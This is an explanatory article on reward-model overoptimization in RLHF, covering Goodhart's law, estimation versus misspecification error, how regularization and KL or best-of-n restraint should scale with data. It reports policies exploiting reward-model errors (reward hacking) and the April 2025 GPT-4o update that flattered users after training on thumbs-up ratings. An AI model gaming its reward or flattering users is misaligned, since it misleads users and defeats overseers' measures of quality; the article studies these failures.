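# How More Data Changes the Best Amount of Restraint in Optimizing a Proxy

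## What are a proxy, its two kinds of error, and restraint?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of their true objective, which they cannot easily measure. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn tries to raise their test scores, because learning is hard to see and scores are available within weeks. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes a proxy as a locally valid approximation to the true objective. It is only locally valid because the two agree well enough in the circumstances where someone chose the proxy, and optimization tends to change those circumstances.

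Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the maxim that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart himself wrote about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control. Lambert points out in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models, that the popular wording is a later paraphrase.

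The maxim doesn't specify how much optimization is too much. A school can give test scores a fair amount of attention before the teaching suffers, and how much depends on how good the test is. Engineers who optimize a proxy in machine learning usually hold back because too much optimization can likewise harm the real goal. But when the proxy is good, holding back means missing gains that further optimization would bring. More data usually make a proxy better, but only in some respects, so the right amount of restraint is hard to determine.

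### A reward model and the policy that engineers optimize against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a useful example because both the proxy and the optimization are explicit. Engineers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from a public dataset in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user's preference for the second answer is one data point.

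From many such comparisons the engineers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually a language model with a new final layer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing.

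The engineers then push the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. They call the language model the policy, and it gives a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In both methods, the reward model's score is the proxy, and the true objective is how good the response really is.

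Experimenters can't measure the true objective directly, so they often replace it with a gold reward, a score they treat as the truth in the experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard to label comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They use the term overoptimization for optimizing a proxy so hard that the true objective suffers. As optimization continues, the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls.

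Besides comparisons by people, developers now also build proxies from AI labels and from programs that check answers, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit their rewards. The division of errors that follows applies to those proxies too.

### Estimation error and misspecification bias

Estimation error comes from having finite, noisy data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how severe it can be in an example with three possible responses. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares response 1 with response 2 a thousand times, but with response 3 only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, response 1 loses that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it loses, the best fit to the data puts the reward of response 3 infinitely far above that of response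 1, because widening the gap always makes the one recorded result more probable. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward then chooses response 3, even though its true reward is 0.

More data fixes this. In a hundred comparisons between responses 1 and 3, response 1 would win about 73, give or take four or five, so the order would almost certainly be right. As the number of comparisons grows without limit, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones, provided that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and every response keeps appearing in the data.

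Misspecification bias is the error that stays even with unlimited data. It has two parts, and they call for different remedies.

Capacity error arises when the model is too small or too simple to express the pattern in the labels. Suppose someone fits a straight line to people's heights at every age from birth to eighty. Because people stop growing before about twenty, the line overestimates the heights of both newborns and eighty-year-olds. A million extra measurements would only estimate the same wrong line more precisely, but a curve with a few more parameters would remove most of the error. In RLHF, capacity error occurs when a reward model is too small to tell a sound argument from one that merely looks sound, even where the labels distinguish the two.

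Label error arises when the labels differ systematically from what people want. For example, an algorithm in American health care used patients' future costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, less money had gone to Black patients than to other patients with comparable illness, so the algorithm gave them lower scores for need. A larger model would have predicted costs better without changing the gap between cost and need.

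Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, reserve the term label bias for systematic errors of measurement, such as using arrests as a measure of crime when the police patrol some districts more heavily than others. Random errors, such as an annotator occasionally pressing the wrong button, are much more benign because with enough comparisons the majority preference in each pair still comes out right. That kind of noise belongs with estimation error.

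In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such feedback as sometimes favouring agreeable responses, though the company thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem. More ratings would have measured users' approval more accurately, but approval was the wrong thing to measure.

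The division can be written as an identity. Let r* be the true objective, r_L the reward that unlimited labels of the same kind would imply, r_F the closest that the reward model's architecture can come to r_L, and r̂ the reward model that the engineers actually get. Then for any response

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r_F) + (r_F − r_L) + (r_L − r*).

The terms on the right are estimation error, capacity error and label error, in that order. Gao and colleagues make the most important of these distinctions when they separate the mismatch between a reward model and its labels from the mismatch between the labels and human intent. The terms may cancel for a particular response, but an optimizer searches for responses with a high r̂, and among those it will over-represent the ones where the errors add up in the same direction.

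Which reward model is "closest" depends on which responses the comparisons include, because a small model cannot be right everywhere. These responses normally come from the starting policy, but the policy produces different ones as optimization proceeds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this shift and shows that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. What counts as unlimited data therefore depends on coverage, meaning how well the starting policy samples the responses that a better policy would give.

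Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. On this view, estimation error can cause overoptimization, as misspecification bias can. Lambert comes close to attributing overoptimization to misspecification bias alone and treating estimation error as a matter of overfitting. He describes overfitting as a model doing well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task, and overoptimization as the policy really improving on a proxy that is the wrong metric. The example with three responses favours Gao and colleagues' view. Its labels measure the right thing and its reward model can express the right answer, yet the policy ends up on a worthless response because of one unlucky comparison. If overoptimization came only from a wrong metric, more data of the same sort could never reduce it.

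### Restraint in fitting the proxy

Restraint is anything that keeps a fitted model or an optimized policy from following its proxy completely. In RLHF, restraint can be applied at two stages. The first is reward model training, where the risk is fitting the finite set of comparisons too closely.

A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the training loss, so large parameters are worthwhile only if they improve the fit to the data enough to offset the penalty. Weight decay has a similar effect by shrinking the parameters slightly at each training step. Early stopping ends training before the model fits its data as closely as it can. Practitioners often train a reward model for a single pass through the comparisons because, as Zhu and colleagues note, its loss on held-out data can get worse after that.

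Without a penalty, the fitted gap from the single comparison between responses 1 and 3 is infinite. Adding a penalty of one tenth of the squared gap to the loss from that comparison reduces the fitted gap to about 1.2. If response 3 happened to win, the order is still wrong, but the error is now finite.

### Restraint in optimizing against the proxy

Engineers can also apply restraint later, when they optimize the policy against a fixed reward model. They measure how far the policy has moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, π₀. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y that the new policy, π, produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely gave. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

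OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers a helpful way to picture a nat. If a policy draws from π₀ until a response falls into a chosen subset, its divergence from π₀ is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. Keeping only the better half of responses gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.7 nats, and keeping only the top hundredth gives about 4.6 nats.

For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. This equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n, which gives

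KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, the same as keeping only the top sixth of responses. Raising n to 1,000 increases it to 5.9 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws. Because the divergence grows so slowly with n, best-of-n is a rather gentle optimizer.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence and is not always exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, whose divergence never exceeds 0.7 nats however large n is. The paper also proves that the formula is nearly exact when the n draws rarely include the same response twice, as is usual with long texts.

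Engineers can limit the divergence in several ways. With a KL penalty they maximize the average proxy score minus τ times the divergence, and the best policy then has the form

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r̂(y)/τ),

so a large τ keeps it near the start and a small τ lets it chase the score. With a divergence budget they maximize the score subject to KL ≤ K. With best-of-n they keep n small. A penalty and a budget are two handles on the same thing, and early work on RLHF in fact adjusted the penalty during training until the divergence hit a target, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, recounts. Gao and colleagues found that in their runs a KL penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping the run early did, though they suspected that this depended on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. A budget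 of 10 nats is therefore strict for one method and loose for another.

### Why the two are easy to confuse

Both kinds of restraint are called regularization. Liu and colleagues, for instance, describe the KL penalty as regularization in the ordinary statistical sense, and both kinds include early stopping. They are also easy to confuse mathematically, because the formula for the penalized policy depends on r̂ and τ only through the ratio r̂/τ. A ridge penalty that halved every reward would therefore have exactly the same effect as doubling τ. For best-of-n, the halving would have no effect, since it doesn't change the ranking of responses.

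Restraint in the fit changes the reward model and can reduce estimation error while adding some bias. Restraint in the optimization leaves the reward model unchanged and limits how much the policy can exploit its errors. When a reward model fits bad labels very well, the fit may need little or no ridge penalty while the policy needs a good deal of restraint.

Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for training models to use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the KL penalty for diverging from the starting policy. He links the penalty's smaller role to rewards that a program can verify, which he judges much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

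*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the divergence budget should depend on the number of comparisons used to learn the proxy reward model. The same question applies to the ridge penalty. A larger budget, a larger n and a smaller penalty all mean less restraint, which seems more reasonable as estimation error shrinks. How far should each kind of restraint fall as data grow, and how much of it is left when only misspecification bias remains?

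## Why does the best amount of regularization fall as data grow, and where does it stop?

Regularization reduces the error caused by noise in the data but adds some bias. As data accumulate, the noise averages out and regularization has less error to reduce, so the best amount of it falls. It stops falling at a level that depends on the errors that do not average out. An example with a single unknown number shows both effects.

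### One number, measured with noise and an offset

Suppose someone wants to know the true quality, q, of a response. Across responses, q has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The only evidence is n readings, such as ratings from n people. Each reading is q plus an offset, b, plus random noise.

The noise, which produces estimation error, has a variance of 100 and differs in every reading. The offset, which is label error, is the same in every reading of a given response. It might arise because raters as a group are too fond of the response's confident tone. Across responses, the offset varies with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.25, and it is unrelated to q. Nobody knows its value for any particular response.

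Let m be the average of the n readings. It equals q + b plus the averaged noise, which has a variance of 100/n. The obvious estimate of q is m itself. A more cautious estimate is s·m, where s is usually between 0 and 1, and the shrinkage is 1 − s. The average squared error of the cautious estimate is

(1 − s)² + s²(0.25 + 100/n).

The first term is the squared bias that shrinking causes, and the second is the measurement error that still gets through. When s = 1, the first term is zero and all of the measurement error gets through. Lowering s slightly to 0.99 adds only 0.0001 to the first term, but it cuts the second by 2%. Some shrinkage therefore pays unless the measurement error is already tiny, and even then a smaller amount pays. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best value,

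s = 1/(1.25 + 100/n).

The denominator is the total variance of m, and the numerator is the part that comes from true quality. The best multiplier is therefore the share of m's variance that reflects real differences in quality between responses.

The same result can be written as a ridge penalty. If x is the estimate, then minimizing the average of (reading − x)² plus λx² gives x = m/(1 + λ). The best penalty is therefore

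λ = 0.25 + 100/n.

The best amount of regularization here has one part for each kind of error. With n readings, the part that guards against noise falls in proportion to 1/n, while the part that guards against the offset stays at 0.25.

### What happens when held-out readings set the shrinkage

Analysts can't use that formula directly, because they don't observe q or know how large the offsets are. They usually use cross-validation instead, which means holding back some of the readings, computing m from the rest, and picking the value of s for which s·m best predicts the readings held back.

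The trouble is that the held-out readings contain the same offset as the others, so they are really readings of q + b. Apart from the noise in the held-out readings, which is the same for every s, the analyst is minimizing

1.25(1 − s)² + s²(100/n).

The best s for this purpose is 1.25/(1.25 + 100/n), which corresponds to a penalty of 80/n, without the constant 0.25. The table compares the two choices, assuming the analyst has enough responses to find the held-out optimum exactly.

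| Readings per response, n | Shrinkage that best predicts true quality | Shrinkage that best predicts held-out readings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.008 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0 |

With ten readings the two columns almost agree, because the noise is much larger than the offset and both show heavy shrinkage. Choosing the shrinkage with held-out readings then raises the squared error in estimating q by less than 1%. The increase is 5% at 100 readings, 18% at 1,000, and 25% with unlimited readings, where the squared error is 0.25 instead of the 0.20 that was possible. More data still reduce the error in both cases, but the choice of shrinkage gets worse as the validation results come to look more reliable.

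More careful cross-validation would not help, because the readings don't show how much of the variation between responses comes from quality and how much from offset. With many readings of each of many responses, an analyst can use the scatter within each response to learn that the noise variance is 100. The analyst can also learn that the underlying averages have a variance of 1.25 across responses. The true split of that 1.25 is 1 for quality and 0.25 for offset, but splits of 1.25 and 0, or 0.5 and 0.75, would produce identical data. With unlimited readings, the best shrinkage is 0.20 for the first split, zero for the second and 0.60 for the third.

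The missing information has to come from outside the instrument, for example from a second group of raters whose offsets are independent of the first group's. Their offsets would add the same amount to the prediction error for every s, so the s that best predicted their ratings would also best predict true quality. This works even if the second group's offsets are larger than the first's. But if the two groups share some of their prejudices, the comparison misses the shared part.

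In this example, the floor is the offset variance divided by the sum of the offset and quality variances, or 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. This formula assumes that the offset is unrelated to quality. If raters instead reported exactly half of every true value, the best multiplier with unlimited readings would be 2, and any shrinkage would be a mistake. Shrinkage still helps with unlimited readings when label error adds variation unrelated to quality, but not when the error only compresses the real differences.

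### Ridge regression with a fixed number of parameters

Ridge regression does the same thing for many unknown numbers. It predicts a label from d features by choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors plus Λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Dividing this total by the number of observations, n, gives the average squared error plus Λ/n times the sum of the squared coefficients. Some papers report the total penalty, Λ, and others report the penalty per observation, Λ/n, and the two can behave quite differently as data grow.

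The best penalty is easy to derive if the coefficients come from a Gaussian prior. Suppose that the label noise has variance σ² and each coefficient has prior variance r²/d, so the prior variances add up to r². The most probable coefficients given the data then minimize

(sum of squared errors)/(2σ²) + (sum of squared coefficients)·d/(2r²).

Multiplying through by 2σ² gives the sum of squared errors a weight of one and the penalty a weight of Λ = σ²d/r², which does not depend on the number of observations. Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, give the equivalent penalty per observation, σ²d/(r²n), and note that with this prior no other estimator linear in the labels has a lower average error. The total penalty is constant because the prior counts as a fixed amount of evidence, so the prior's weight relative to the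 data falls as 1/n. With one parameter, a noise variance of 100 and a prior variance of 1, the penalty per observation is 100/n, which is the noise part of the penalty in the example above.

The result doesn't really need a prior. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) treats the true coefficients as fixed and splits the data into uncorrelated directions. If S is the sum of squares of the data along a direction, ridge regression with total penalty Λ multiplies the unpenalized coefficient there by S/(S + Λ). The paper shows that the best Λ equals the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the squared true coefficients. The weights depend on S and Λ, but S grows in proportion to the number of observations n in every direction, so the relative weights converge. The best Λ therefore approaches a constant, and its effect fades because S keeps growing.

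These derivations assume that the labels are right on average and that a linear model can express the truth. *A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) explains that when a linear model is too simple, more data lead it to the best linear approximation for the kind of inputs in the data. Any remaining penalty would only move the fit away from that approximation. Capacity error alone therefore puts no floor under the best penalty, as long as people use the model on the same kind of inputs.

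When that condition fails, shrinkage can help even with unlimited data. For the straight line fitted to people's heights, suppose that height rises steadily from 50 cm at birth to 170 cm at age twenty and then stays constant. With unlimited data spread evenly over ages up to eighty, the fitted line passes through 155 cm at age forty and rises by 0.94 cm a year. No other line does better over the whole range. But if someone uses the line only for adults, cutting its slope by 60% while keeping the height at forty fixed reduces the typical error from 17 cm to 13 cm. The line has no estimation error, so shrinkage helps here because the inputs have changed. A reward model faces a similar change when optimization leads the policy to produce new kinds of response.

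Label error creates a floor even when the inputs stay the same. As data grow, the regression converges to the sum of the best linear approximations of the truth and of the label error. If raters overvalue long answers and length is a feature, its coefficient will include their full bias even with unlimited data. Testing on held-out labels from the same raters will not expose the bias, because those labels contain the same bias.

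### When parameters grow along with the data

In machine learning, people rarely keep the number of parameters fixed as they collect more data. In one set of simulations, Timmermans and Alvarez kept the number of parameters at 90% of the number of observations and the noise variance at 1. The median best total penalty was about 17 with 20 observations, 90 with 100 and 450 with 500. The best penalty per observation therefore stayed at roughly 0.8 to 0.9 even as the amount of data grew 25-fold.

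This follows from the formula σ²d/(r²n) because d/n is now constant. It also depends on the total signal, r², staying fixed as parameters are added. In the simulations the squared true coefficients always summed to 1, so adding parameters left less signal for each one. If each new parameter added as much signal as the existing ones, r² would grow with d, the best total penalty would stay constant, and the best penalty per observation would again fall as 1/n.

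A poorly chosen penalty can greatly increase test error. The library scikit-learn uses a total penalty of 1 by default. In the same simulations, the median test error with that default rose from about 1.4 at 20 observations to about 2.5 at 500, while the best penalty kept it below 1.2. Lin and Dobriban (2020) found a similar problem in the two-layer linear networks they studied in *What Causes the Test Error?* A small penalty held constant across problem sizes can leave a peak in test error near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit its data exactly. Tuning the penalty for each size avoids the peak.

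### When the best penalty is zero or negative

In an ordinary regression with correct labels, some noise, and more observations than parameters, a small positive penalty always beats none, for the same reason that lowering s slightly below 1 helped earlier. With more parameters than observations, this isn't guaranteed. Richards and colleagues show that a penalty of zero can be best even with noisy labels, if the larger true coefficients belong to the directions in which the data vary most and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise.

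This happens because such models already contain some regularization. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, separate a few directions with high variance from a long tail of directions with low variance. In their bounds on the error, the summed variance of the tail is added to the explicit penalty. The many minor directions can absorb noise in the labels, which restrains the fit along the major ones about as much as a penalty would. If this built-in penalty is larger than the best one, a negative explicit penalty can cancel part of it and improve the fit. Tsigler and Bartlett find that this can happen when the variances drop sharply and then level off, again with a strong signal.

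Kim and Oh find a related case in small datasets. If a conservative penalty has already suppressed low-variance directions that carry much of the signal, the best correction is a negative penalty. A penalty λ multiplies the coefficient along a direction with variance μ by μ/(μ + λ), so a negative λ enlarges the coefficient. But λ must stay above minus the smallest variance, or the problem no longer has a unique solution.

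In these cases, the penalty an engineer sets is only part of the restraint. The shape of the data can also provide plenty of regularization, so a best penalty of zero doesn't show that unrestrained fitting is best.

### When the noise model is wrong

The ridge formula also relies on a correct description of the noise. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show what can happen when that description is wrong. In their simplest experiment, the true relationship is a flat line at zero. Half of the observations scatter around it with ordinary noise, and the other half lie exactly at the origin with no noise. The model can express the flat line perfectly, and the labels are right on average, so its only mistake is to assume the same noise variance everywhere.

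The noiseless points lead to severe overfitting, even though they lie exactly on the right answer. When Grünwald and van Ommen let Bayesian inference average over models of increasing complexity, it gave more and more weight to complex models as the sample grew, and these predicted badly. With Bayesian ridge regression on a single large model, the estimates eventually recovered, but only after far more data than a correct noise model would have needed.

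Their remedy is to raise the likelihood of the data to a power η below 1, so that each observation counts for less. In one example with 100 observations and polynomials of up to degree 50, their method chose an η of about 0.4, which makes the data count as about 40 observations. In ridge regression, lowering η is equivalent to raising the penalty. Standard Bayesian methods for choosing the penalty selected far too little regularization because they rely on the same mistaken noise model.

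Held-out data can help here, unlike in the example with the offset, because the labels are sound, but how well it works depends on how predictions are scored. For ridge regression with a fixed noise variance, Grünwald and van Ommen's method comes close to ordinary cross-validation on squared error, while cross-validation on the logarithm of the predicted probability fails. Cross-validation also had serious problems in other versions of their experiments. A wrong noise model can keep the best penalty well above the textbook value over a long range of sample sizes, even where it creates no permanent floor.

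### Weight decay in language models

The largest recent experiments on how regularization should change with data come from language-model pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The usual regularizer is weight decay, customarily set to 0.1. It roughly resembles a penalty per observation, because each training step shrinks the weights slightly and also updates them using a gradient averaged over a batch of text. The match isn't exact because weight decay also interacts with the learning rate and the number of steps.

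The customary weight decay of 0.1 is much too low when text is scarce and training makes many passes over it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens and tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. At 0.1, the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million parameters. With tuned weight decay, the loss on held-out text fell steadily as models grew.

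In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of text as well. The table shows the best weight decay they found for each combination.

| Parameters | 100 million tokens | 200 million tokens | 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 140 million | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 257 million | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 664 million | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
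| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

In four of the five rows, quadrupling the text cut the best weight decay to a quarter of its previous value, as the 1/n rule for ridge regression with fixed parameters would suggest. In the fifth, it fell by half. When model and data grew together, the best value hardly changed. It was 0.4 for 72 million parameters with 100 million tokens, for 140 million with 200 million, and for 257 million with 400 million. This resembles the ridge simulations in which the number of parameters grew with the number of observations.

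The agreement is suggestive, but it isn't strong evidence. The values that Xu and colleagues tried were mostly a factor of two apart, so smaller changes in the best value would not show. They also tuned the learning rate and the number of passes in each cell, and in every row the best number of passes was twice as high with 400 million tokens as with 100 million.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, separated these influences by searching for the best weight decay in 110 combinations of unique tokens, parameters and passes. They used between 25 and 400 million unique tokens and models with 30 to 398 million parameters. The best weight decay was roughly proportional to

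(unique tokens)^−0.870 × (parameters)^0.398 × (passes)^0.660.

With the same model and number of passes, ten times as much text therefore reduces the best weight decay by a factor of about 7.4, a little less than the ten in the ridge formula. For a model with 398 million parameters that makes 32 passes over its data, the full rule gives a weight decay of 0.31 with 100 million tokens and 0.09 with 400 million. More passes call for more weight decay, which makes sense because repeated text gives the model more chances to memorize noise but adds no new evidence.

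Under Baron and colleagues' rule, multiplying both parameters and data by four, with the number of passes unchanged, would cut the best weight decay roughly in half. Xu and colleagues found no change when parameters and data grew together. The two groups used different optimizers and slightly different architectures, so either could be right for its own setting. Baron and colleagues also list three earlier rules that conflict with one another: weight decay proportional to 1/tokens, to 1/√(tokens × parameters), or to 1/(model width). None of the three accounts for repeated passes. Baron and colleagues' rule did better than these on a run with 16 times as much computation as the runs used to derive it. The direction of the effect of data is well supported, but the exact exponent is not.

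Leaving weight decay unchanged can hurt performance substantially. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law with a separate term for the harm from repeating data, and found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced that term's coefficient by about 70%. When Baron and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1 for every model and trained on 100 million tokens, the best predicted loss began to worsen once the computing budget passed a fairly modest level.

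Kim and colleagues' work on ensembles supports the explanation in terms of estimation error. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, each trained from different random weights and on the text in a different order. Averaging cancels some of the error from fitting noise. If that error is the reason for weight decay, each member of a large ensemble should need less weight decay than a model used alone, and Kim and colleagues found this. For models with 300 million parameters, lower weight decay and more passes over the same amount of text reduced the estimated loss of an ensemble with unlimited members from 3.34 to 3.27.

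None of these sweeps could have found a floor caused by label error, because they all scored models by their loss on held-out text from the same source as the training text. This corresponds to the right-hand column of the shrinkage table. If people want something from a language model other than predicting that text, the best weight decay for their purpose might level off while the one that minimizes held-out loss keeps falling.

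Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, come closer to testing this. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters at various weight decays, measured the loss on held-out text, and then fine-tuned each model on further tasks, including six sets of reasoning problems. With 20 tokens per parameter, held-out loss was lowest at a weight decay between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, while performance on the reasoning problems after fine-tuning was best at 1.0 for every model. With 140 tokens per parameter, tested on one model with a billion parameters, held-out loss was lowest at 0.1, but performance after fine-tuning was best at 0.3.

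Held-out loss never selected more weight decay than the later tasks did, and it usually selected less. For the one model that they trained both ways, the relative gap also widened with more data, from 0.6 against 1.0 to 0.1 against 0.3, as it does in the shrinkage table. This is thin evidence for the same mechanism, because it comes from a single model and a coarse set of values, and Han and colleagues attribute the benefit to models that adapt more easily to new tasks. They add that in training on fresh text, weight decay mainly keeps the optimization stable and has little to do with overfitting. Their experiment does show that engineers who tune weight decay only on pretraining loss can choose too little for the model's eventual use.

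## How much should an optimizer hold back for a given error in its proxy?

People usually apply a fitted model to inputs much like its training data, so its average error on held-out data is a fair guide to its error in use. This stops being true when a policy optimizes a reward model, because the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. If those responses were rare in the comparison data, they barely affected the average error, but the policy can make them very common.

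### How optimization multiplies an average error

Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses from the starting policy exactly right and overrates the other by one point. Its average error is 0.001. If optimization leads the policy to give the overrated kind of response half the time, the average error rises 500-fold to 0.5, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

There is a general limit on this effect. The average error under the new policy, π, equals the average under the starting policy, π₀, of the error multiplied by the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, which gives

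average error under π ≤ √((1 + χ²) × mean squared error under π₀).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀, and 1 + χ² is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's responses. In the example, 1 + χ² is about 250 and the mean squared error is 0.001, so the limit is 0.5. The actual error reaches this limit because the policy has moved to exactly the responses that the reward model gets wrong.

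The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it is much less sensitive to rare responses. In the example, it is only 2.8 nats. If the overrated responses were one in a million and the new policy still gave them half the time, the KL divergence would rise to 6.2 nats, while χ² would rise to about 250,000. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reason that χ² is the better measure of how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy.

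A divergence budget in nats is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. The quantity 1 + χ² is always at least e^KL, so for a policy at 10 nats it is at least 22,000, and the inequality allows an average error of about 150 times the original root mean square. The allowed error could be far larger, because the KL divergence puts no upper limit on χ².

Best-of-n is safer in this respect, since it never makes a response more than n times as likely as before. When the draws rarely repeat, 1 + χ² equals n²/(2n − 1), which is about n/2. With 1,000 draws, that is about 500, so the average error can be at most about 22 times the original root mean square.

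### When the multiplied error is permanent

More comparisons reduce the mean squared error in this inequality until only misspecification bias remains. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies how a change in the input distribution affects this bias. The labels in its setting are correct on average, so the misspecification is capacity error.

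Their main example is a choice between two functions. The first is wrong by 0.05 on every input, for a squared error of 0.0025. The second is exactly right on 99% of the training inputs and wrong by just under 0.5 on the remaining 1%, so its average squared error is just under 0.0025. With unlimited data, ordinary least squares picks the second function because its average is slightly lower. If all of the new inputs then come from that 1%, its squared error is almost 0.25, about 100 times the first function's.

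Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. They prove that the permanent part of the squared error can grow in proportion to the largest factor by which the change makes any input more common.

They also find a method that avoids this, called disagreement-based regression. It compares two functions only on inputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold, which in this example would be 0.15. The two functions differ by only 0.05 on 99% of the inputs, so the method ignores those and uses the other 1%, where the function that is wrong by almost 0.5 has clearly higher error. With many candidate functions, the method chooses the one whose worst comparison with any other candidate is best. Given enough data, its squared error is at most 17 times the squared misspecification, however much the inputs change. Estimation error still grows with the change in inputs,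 but more data can reduce it.

The method needs at least one available function to be close to the truth on every input. If the best function is close only on average, no method that must choose from the available functions can avoid the amplification. Amortila and colleagues also doubt that the method can run efficiently, so it isn't yet an option for large reward models. It would not help with label error, because it learns the average label, whether or not that average is correct. But it shows that the harm from capacity error depends on how engineers fit the reward model as well as on the error's size.

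### How many responses should best-of-n draw?

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out how much restraint an optimizer needs for a given reward model. They measure the reward model's error with ε, its root mean squared error over the starting policy's responses.

They also need a measure of coverage, C, defined relative to a better policy used for comparison. C is how many times more likely the better policy is than the starting policy to give a response, averaged over the better policy's responses. It equals 1 + χ² for the better policy, and a larger C means worse coverage. For example, a policy that gives only the best tenth of the starting policy's responses has C = 10.

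The regret is the amount by which the average true reward falls short of the better policy's. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most about

C/n + √n·ε.

The C/n term reflects the risk that none of the n draws is a good response, so it falls as n grows. The √n·ε term is the reward model's error multiplied by √n. It rises with n because a larger sample contains more of the rare responses that the reward model badly overrates.

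The two terms are equal when n = (C/ε)^(2/3), which is the n that minimizes the bound, up to a constant factor. So if ε falls to an eighth of its previous value, the best n becomes four times as large. The regret bound at the best n is proportional to C^(1/3)·ε^(2/3).

These are worst-case results with unspecified constants, and the bound applies only when n is at least about C·log(1/ε). Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the regret does grow as √n·ε, so the danger from a large n is not just a weakness of the proof. A large n may do much less harm with a typical reward model than in these problems.

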